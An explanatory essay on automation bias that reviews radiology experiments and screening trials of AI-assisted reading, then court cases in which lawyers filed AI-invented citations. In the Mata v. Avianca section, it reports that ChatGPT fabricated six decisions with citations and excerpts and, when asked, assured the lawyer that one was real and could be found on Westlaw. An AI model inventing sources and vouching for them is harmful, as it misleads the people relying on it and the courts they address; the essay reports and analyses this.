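Some researchers also had the same radiologists read the images without AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed six radiologists 90 chest X-rays and asked whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and had no AI the first time. The other three times, the experimenter read aloud a label for each image, "Normal" or "Abnormal", that supposedly came from an AI. The label was wrong for 12 images, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy chests labelled abnormal. The researchers left out one radiologist who did not fully believe the cover story.

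In *Automation bias in action*, published in the journal *Radiology*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product from Lunit. They recruited ten readers from England's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, and judged them again with it six weeks later while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI marked every region that it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

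The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, or 32 percentage points. They found little more than half as many of these cancers as they had found alone. On the AI's 14 false alarms, however, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The table converts these figures into errors, so that they can stand beside Bernstein's:

| Experiment and AI mistake | Reader errors without AI | Reader errors with AI |
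|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, missed cancer | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| Bernstein, false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Taib, missed cancer | 29% | 61% |
| Taib, false alarm | 79% | 61% |

These comparisons are stronger evidence than Dratsch's because the images and the readers are the same in both columns. But both experiments are small. Bernstein's figures for missed cancers come from five people reading four images, or 20 readings per condition. In both experiments, the unaided reading always came first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of seeing the images again.

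Dratsch had suggested that making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions might reduce automation bias. Bernstein and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. The radiologists then accepted false alarms slightly more often (86.0%, against 80.5% when they expected the result to be deleted). The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when a disagreement would stay on record. The difference is only about two readings in 40, but it is a reason to think that the effect of accountability may depend on what radiologists have to account for.

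### Why false alarms did less harm

Taib and colleagues conclude that readers may dismiss false alarms but are misled when the AI marks nothing. This is plausible because a trained reader can check a marked spot and often see that nothing is wrong. When the AI marks nothing, the reader can catch an error only by searching the whole breast as they would without AI.

This would explain why false alarms did no harm, but not why readers did better with them than without any AI. One clue is a normal mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, which had made three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The researchers counted any mark on a healthy woman as a false alarm, but a score of 35 might well reassure a reader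 already worried about a shadow. If so, some of the suggestions counted as wrong were fairly good advice.

The readers may also have recalled fewer women the second time, whatever the AI marked. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together, as may have happened to Alberdi's readers with CAD. In this study, the readers recalled 79% of the 14 healthy women when working alone and 61% with the AI. If the same drop in recalls accounts for 18 of the 32 points lost on the missed cancers, the missing marks account for about 14.

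These high recall rates are partly due to the test's mix of cases. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a reading list with many cancers can shift a radiologist's threshold for calling an image abnormal without the radiologist noticing.

Bernstein's radiologists did follow false alarms, so the asymmetry Taib found is not a general rule. The supposed AI gave them only a verdict, without a score that might have helped them judge how seriously to take it. They were also deciding whether to recommend a CT scan, which is an easier decision than recommending a biopsy.

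Taib and colleagues advise setting an AI's threshold so that it misses as few cancers as possible without adding marks. These aims conflict, since a lower threshold normally produces more marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

### Where the readers looked

Readers looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer. They made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. On false alarms each fixation was a little shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie assigns the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract places them on the false alarms.)

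An attention-based account of over-reliance predicts changes in this direction. Seeing the images a second time probably doesn't explain them, because Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that true suggestions left fixations unchanged. But differences this small can hardly account for the loss of almost half the cancers found. The published gaze averages also don't distinguish readers who never looked at the tumour from those who looked and dismissed it, and the two groups would need different remedies.

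In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues measured where 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions looked as they read mammograms with and without an approved AI tool. With the tool, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the AI has flagged the cancer, but could lead them to miss a cancer elsewhere.

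### Judging the image before seeing the advice

The obvious way to keep AI from influencing a radiologist's search is to hide its output until the search is over. The approved instructions for CAD required this order. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls this second reading. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the image and the AI's results together. The guide's review of studies on CAD for chest scans found that concurrent reading was usually faster than second reading and only minimally less accurate.

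In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan recommends that radiologists read an image before seeing the AI's suggestion, calling this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. Pesapane's own experiment gives little support for this claim.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three phases at least a month apart. They read alone in the first phase, with an AI in the second, and with the AI and heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps coloured the parts of each image that most influenced the AI's output. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw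 half of these altered recommendations before making their own judgement and half afterwards.

| When the radiologist saw the wrong advice | Followed it, AI alone | Followed it, AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before judging | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After judging | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

In the bottom row, "followed" means that a radiologist changed a correct first impression to the AI's wrong category. The top row probably includes some cases where the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without the AI, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories are easy to confuse. The real advantage of judging first may therefore be smaller than the two points in the table.

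In a more direct test, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers at once, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing them. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the other group.

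But the vets who judged first resisted good advice as well as bad. On the findings where experts disagree least, they were right more often than the vets who saw the advice at once when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). At those rates, seeing the advice at once gives better results whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. With so few vets, these differences could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others.

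The vets who judged first changed their minds on only about 5% of the findings where the AI disagreed with them, and they rated it less useful. Judging first did not take them longer, which surprised the researchers. Pesapane's radiologists, by contrast, gave up correct first impressions in a third of the altered cases. They had only one category to reconsider, and the AI's suggestion was one step away from it, while the vets would have had to reopen a long list of completed answers. Whether judging first helps may depend on how easy it is to revise the judgement.

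### Whether explanations help

Wrong AI advice misled the radiologists in Pesapane's study half as often when heatmaps came with it, possibly because the heatmaps helped them notice when the AI had reached its answer for a bad reason. But the heatmaps always came in the third phase, after the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice and seen dozens of wrong recommendations, so they may have become better at the cases or warier of the AI. No comparison group used the AI twice without heatmaps, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following wrong advice given before they judged a mammogram were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without, a weaker effect than the raw counts give (0.38).

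Bernstein's experiment has a similar weakness, because the session in which the supposed AI drew boxes around suspicious areas always came last. In that session, the radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers it had labelled normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The boxes appeared only on images labelled abnormal, so they could not have pointed to any of these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for the mislabelled ones.

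Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning radiologists to three groups. One saw only the AI's suggestion, one also saw a heatmap, and one saw a heatmap and a chart of the features that supposedly led to the suggestion. The groups made about the same number of errors, but the heatmaps were drawn by hand, so the result may not hold for heatmaps produced by software. Radiologists who had watched a video on the pitfalls of AI did no better than those who had watched one on its benefits or none at all.

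Some explanations of AI advice make people accept it faster without making them better at judging it. In an experiment reported in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each with advice from a simulated AI. "Local" explanations put a box around the abnormality, while "global" ones showed similar images from earlier patients. The physicians made up their minds about the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong.

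| AI advice | Physician accuracy with boxes | Physician accuracy with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes improved accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and reduced it by 2.5 when it was wrong. If all errors matter equally, boxes are the better choice on average for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. Faster trust is therefore not always harmful. Explanations are supposed to help physicians recognise wrong advice, but neither kind helped much with that.

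Heatmaps can reduce accuracy before the user sees any diagnosis from the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. The participants answered first, then saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis. Heatmaps made no difference to accuracy overall, but on images that showed an injury or disease they lowered it from 65.9% to 57.6%. Seeing the diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants viewed the images on their phones, so these results are weak evidence of how a good tool would affect accuracy on a proper screen.

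Other experiments found benefits. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), heatmaps and certainty scores helped readers tell benign lumps from malignant ones. The researchers had already cropped each mammogram to the lump, so readers didn't have to search for it and a heatmap had little to distract them from. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that marked-up advice on chest X-rays clearly helped emergency and internal medicine doctors but made little difference to radiologists.

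Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation for these mixed results in *Fool Me Once?*. They had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation for a quarter of the images, and with a heatmap, a written explanation or both for the rest, in random order. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions.

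Three radiologists had also scored how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the advice was right. An explanation can describe a shadow on an X-ray accurately and still attribute it to the wrong disease. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. For example, participants were more likely to spot the mistake if the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed lung and gave a poor explanation. They were more likely to accept the mistake if it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a good explanation.

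On that account, an explanation exposes an error only when the explanation is visibly bad too, which is another reason for caution about Pesapane's heatmaps. The researchers altered the AI's recommendations after it had made them. If they left its heatmaps unchanged, radiologists would have seen a wrong category beside a heatmap that supported the right one. When a real AI mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour, its heatmap will normally highlight that same tissue, which matches the mistake.

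## How radiologists use AI in screening trials and routine reading

In the experiments with wrong suggestions, researchers deliberately made the AI fail often. It fails much less often in ordinary screening, so its help there could outweigh the harm. In two large European screening studies, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. After each woman's X-rays, a computer randomly assigned her either to standard double reading or to reading with an AI product called Transpara.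 In the AI group, the reading went as follows:

1. Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with each score meant to cover about a tenth of all examinations.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start but first read the images without marks. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, the radiologist then looked at the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Examinations with lower scores had no marks.
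4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions for the 1% of examinations with the highest risk were to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong.

Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 92% had a single reader. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

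The researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, and write that they designed the procedure "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Low scores were meant to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less inclined to dismiss cancers. Limiting the marks to high-risk examinations also reduced the false marks that had burdened radiologists using CAD.

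### The final results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

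| Measure | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. In an earlier analysis of 80,000 women, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345 against 83,231).

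These rates imply that radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still help some women, but others may have had cancers that would never have made them ill.

Over-reliance did not cancel the benefit of AI in this trial, even though most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

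### What a net gain can hide

Lång and colleagues concluded from the earlier analysis that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate was the same in both groups. But that rate reflects only commission errors, and in Taib's experiment the harm came from cancers the AI had missed. Interval cancers are better evidence, since a cancer that a radiologist passes over because of a low score may well be diagnosed before the next screening. But the published interval cancer rate combines the cancers the AI flagged with those it missed.

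Overall sensitivity can rise even when radiologists find fewer of the cancers that the AI misses. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 1,000 women have cancer and the AI flags 850 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 680 of those 850 cancers and 60 of the other 150, or 740 in all. With AI, they find 775 of the 850 but only 30 of the 150, or 805 in all. Sensitivity rises from 74% to 80.5%, much as it did in MASAI, although radiologists find half as many of the cancers that the AI misses.

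MASAI's results can't show whether something like this happened, because the researchers never ran the AI on the control group's mammograms. They plan to store the trial's images for reanalysis, which would make it possible to count the low-scoring cancers found in each group. That analysis would still compare one reader who had seen the score with two who had not.

Radiologists had few chances to correct the AI's low scores. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, they found six cancers, or one in about 5,000 examinations. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would find one about every 100 hours. The low-prevalence effect would make such rare cancers easier to miss.

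### PRAIM and its alert

PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme, provides evidence on how radiologists treated mammograms that an AI classified as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. For each examination, a radiologist could use ordinary software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

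The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. As the instructions for CAD had required, the radiologist judged the images before seeing what the software had marked. But alerts were far rarer than CAD's marks, appearing for only one woman in 117.

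The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Each of the 1,156 rejected alerts could be a correct decision or a missed cancer. We need follow-up data to know how many were missed cancers, and therefore whether radiologists relied on the alerts too little.

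In PRAIM, radiologists detected an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. These estimates depend on statistical adjustment because the study did not assign women at random. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Ductal carcinoma in situ, which does not always become invasive, accounted for about 0.6 of the estimated one extra cancer per 1,000 women.

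The AI also assessed the control group's mammograms, so the published counts allow a rough comparison that MASAI's do not:

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

On mammograms tagged "normal", radiologists in the AI group found cancers at little more than half the control group's rate. Over-reliance on the tag would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The counts are small, and the comparison does not adjust for which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI. If the tag had reassured radiologists, they should also have recalled fewer women, but the AI group recalled slightly more. Some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag too, because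 it appeared in the worklist before they chose their software.

If the tag did cause the difference, the loss was still much smaller than the gain from the alerts. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, when they would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. That is a loss of about 16 cancers, compared with 204 diagnosed after an alert.

Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds over those with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readings in the control group. Both studies took place while radiologists were new to the tools. Eisemann and colleagues expect that behaviour might change as radiologists get used to them, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if AI proves safe.

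### Radiologists who gave good predictions too little weight

An AI that is better than most radiologists does not necessarily improve their work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probability of various chest conditions. The radiologists estimated the same probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

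Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they gave it a probability in the middle range.

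To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if not. The researchers fitted this equation:

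log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds before seeing the AI

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*). Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias if *b* is larger than *d* and "automation neglect" if it is smaller. Their best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

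Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI gives a prediction that is 16 times as probable if the patient has the disease as if they don't. The ideal reasoner multiplies the odds by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist with the estimated weights reaches only about 38%.

Radiologists who give good evidence too little weight still move in the right direction, so underweighting would reduce the benefit of AI but can't explain why its predictions sometimes did harm. The researchers attribute the harm to a second mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as a separate piece of evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray and partly repeated what they had already noticed.

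Radiologists can revise their estimates in the wrong direction if they ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a probability of 30%. On its own, that looks like evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow for which the AI would usually give 60%, a prediction of 30% is a reason to be less worried. Someone who ignores the overlap would become more worried instead. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it, and urging radiologists to trust the AI more would not correct both mistakes.

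Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. PRAIM's data offer some support for leaving certain cases to the AI. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 17% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower.

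Radiologists in the experiment had 50 example cases to learn from, far less experience than they would get from using a tool every day. CheXpert also gave only probabilities, without showing the location of the suspected problem, whereas the alerts in PRAIM marked the suspicious area. An alert that marks something a radiologist overlooked may be easier to use than a probability the radiologist has to combine with an existing opinion.

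### Differences between radiologists

The average effect of AI in Agarwal's experiment was roughly zero, but 48% of the radiologists improved with it while others got worse. Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the data from 140 of the participants to find out who benefits. AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale and increased another's by 1.3, with the rest in between. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

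Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would gain from using AI, and neither did their accuracy without it. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but this pattern largely disappeared when they used separate cases. This suggests that the pattern came mostly from chance variation in the first scores, which may also explain Povyakalo's result for the best readers.

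These results are compatible with Dratsch's finding that very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually about right. When the AI's probability was off by more than 80 points, radiologists' own error grew by about 17 points, although only 371 judgements involved AI errors that large. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from AI. If that holds up, testing how accurately radiologists judge their own ability may be more useful than counting their years in practice.

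Newer studies also find that some professionals resist good advice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 comparison from Singapore, found that readers agreed with the AI only slightly more after seeing its output, and the change was not statistically significant. Yet when junior residents and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 67% of the time, mostly about cancers the residents had missed. When consultants and the AI disagreed, it was right 55% of the time, so they had less reason to defer to it.

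For *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca showed X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Doctors missed a subtle collapsed lung in 339 responses, and in 62% of those cases they asked for a CT scan after a correct AI alert. The other 38% is an upper limit on under-reliance, because some doctors may have accepted the diagnosis without wanting a scan. The AI was right on every image, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

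### Whether agreement grows with use

In the first year of routine use of one AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs), radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected only 12%, and the rate then levelled off. This decline would be expected if radiologists came to rely on the tool more as they got used to it. When the tool flagged no clot, they disagreed only 2 to 3% of the time throughout.

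The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right by seeing which flagged patients really had clots. They may also have started checking it less. Rejection rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show whether the radiologist or the tool was right in each disagreement. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged after the tool was introduced, but death rates depend on many things besides how scans are read.

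Interviews give some support to the first explanation. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning where a chest X-ray tool tended to make mistakes and rechecking those areas more carefully. This would be good trust calibration, though people don't always describe their own habits accurately. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* followed five radiologists through 756 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports. The share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. They may have become more efficient or less careful.

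Elsewhere, radiologists remained sceptical after using AI in their own work. In interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software to prioritize chest X-rays*, staff in Britain's National Health Service often thought the software too sensitive, and those who read the most X-rays tended to question its value. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they acted on that attitude, the tool could hardly ever correct their mistakes. However, Skitka's students showed that what people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do.

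Radiologists have some reason for this scepticism. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that developers often train medical AI on clear images with unambiguous diagnoses, so it performs best on cases doctors already find easy. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that such silly mistakes can lead radiologists to dismiss an otherwise reliable AI.

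Kottler recommends tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a radiologist accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is right 95% of the time, someone should talk to that radiologist, who must have accepted at least four of the five wrong results. Even a radiologist who agrees 95% of the time could have accepted all five wrong results and rejected five correct ones. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a statistical method for measuring how agreement changes from one reading session to the next. To tell whether a rise in agreement is a problem, a hospital would also have to find out the patients' actual diagnoses.

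## Invented cases in court filings since Mata v. Avianca

Lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that a language model invented, even though they can check whether a case exists in a minute or two by looking up its citation in a legal database. A radiologist, by comparison, may wait two years to learn whether a shadow on a mammogram was cancer. Court records show in detail how some of the invented cases got past the people who should have caught them.

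### How ChatGPT's cases reached the court

Mata v. Avianca, in 2023, was the first of these incidents to become widely known. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and cited several decisions in support.

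Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) traced where the invented decisions came from. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, had litigated for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, and the firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

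Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled" (paused) by the defendant's bankruptcy. ChatGPT agreed that it was tolled and described the law in general terms, without citing any cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced case names, references and excerpts to fit. In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was correct or whether any court had rejected it.

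The lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. The most prominent, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, had a plausible citation, a docket number and the names of three real judges, but the text made little sense. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turned into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cited itself as a precedent.

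### The checks that could have caught them

Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the documents. Between them, the two lawyers had at least five opportunities to discover that the cases were false:

| Date in 2023 | Available check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Finding each case and reading it in full | Schwartz quoted from ChatGPT's excerpts |
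| 1 March | Review by the lawyer who signed | LoDuca read the document for style and opened none of the cases |
| 15 March | Avianca's reply, listing seven decisions its lawyers could not find | LoDuca forwarded it unread, and Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing |
| 11 and 12 April | Court orders to produce copies of nine decisions | Schwartz put together excerpts, including ones generated by ChatGPT |
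| 25 April | Review of the affidavit enclosing those excerpts | LoDuca signed it, although it stated that one of the cases could not be found |

Schwartz looked for Varghese and couldn't find it. His testimony is unclear about whether he looked before the first filing or only before the affidavit in April, but he didn't tell the court either time. He said at the hearing that he had not imagined ChatGPT could invent a case: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He had found two of ChatGPT's other cases in the firm's research service, which may have made him think the service was just missing this one.

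If that account is true, Schwartz showed clear automation bias, because he had evidence against the machine's answer and explained it away. But his account becomes harder to believe as the warnings accumulate. By mid-April he knew that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the cases. Castel rejected his claim that he still believed the cases were real, and found that he had consciously avoided learning the truth. His later conduct therefore involved concealment at least as much as over-reliance.

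Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It answered that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The screenshots he gave the court are undated, and he gave two accounts of when he asked. In his affidavit of 25 May, he strongly suggested that he had asked before submitting the cases and that the answer had reassured him. On 6 June he declared that he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, which threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was false. The claim that ChatGPT's answer persuaded a doubtful lawyer to file the cases therefore depends on an account he later abandoned.

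LoDuca's mistake was different, because he trusted Schwartz, not ChatGPT. They had worked together for more than 25 years, and LoDuca testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Those years were good evidence of how carefully Schwartz did familiar work, but much weaker evidence here, because he was working in an unfamiliar area of law with a tool he had never used before. LoDuca knew the area of law was unfamiliar to Schwartz but didn't ask how he had done the research.

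Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. The penalty was partly for what the lawyers did after the warnings, and he wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply.

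### A firm with training and a second review

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a large Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, in a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors. These errors can't be explained by the circumstances of Mata three years earlier, which involved a small firm, an unfamiliar area of law and a new tool.

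The firm already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked who had done so. It taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. Somebody broke the AI policy, and the firm's general citation review then missed the errors. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found them.

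Sullivan & Cromwell listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many changed only a page number or a date, but some affected the argument. The firm replaced a quotation attributed to an earlier bankruptcy decision with a description of what the court had found. It also deleted a statement that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning before the other side has been heard. The motion was asking for that kind of relief. A false statement of law is worrying in such a request because a judge who grants it acts before an opponent has had a chance to check the law.

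It isn't clear how much of this was over-reliance on AI. The firm told the court that some of the errors seemed to result wholly or partly from manual mistakes, but it did not identify which ones. It also found mistakes in other documents from the same case that it did not attribute to AI. A review that missed both kinds of error may simply have been hurried, and nothing in the letter shows that the reviewers trusted AI citations more than they would have trusted a junior colleague's. The letter also leaves out which tool the team used and whether anyone opened the cited cases.

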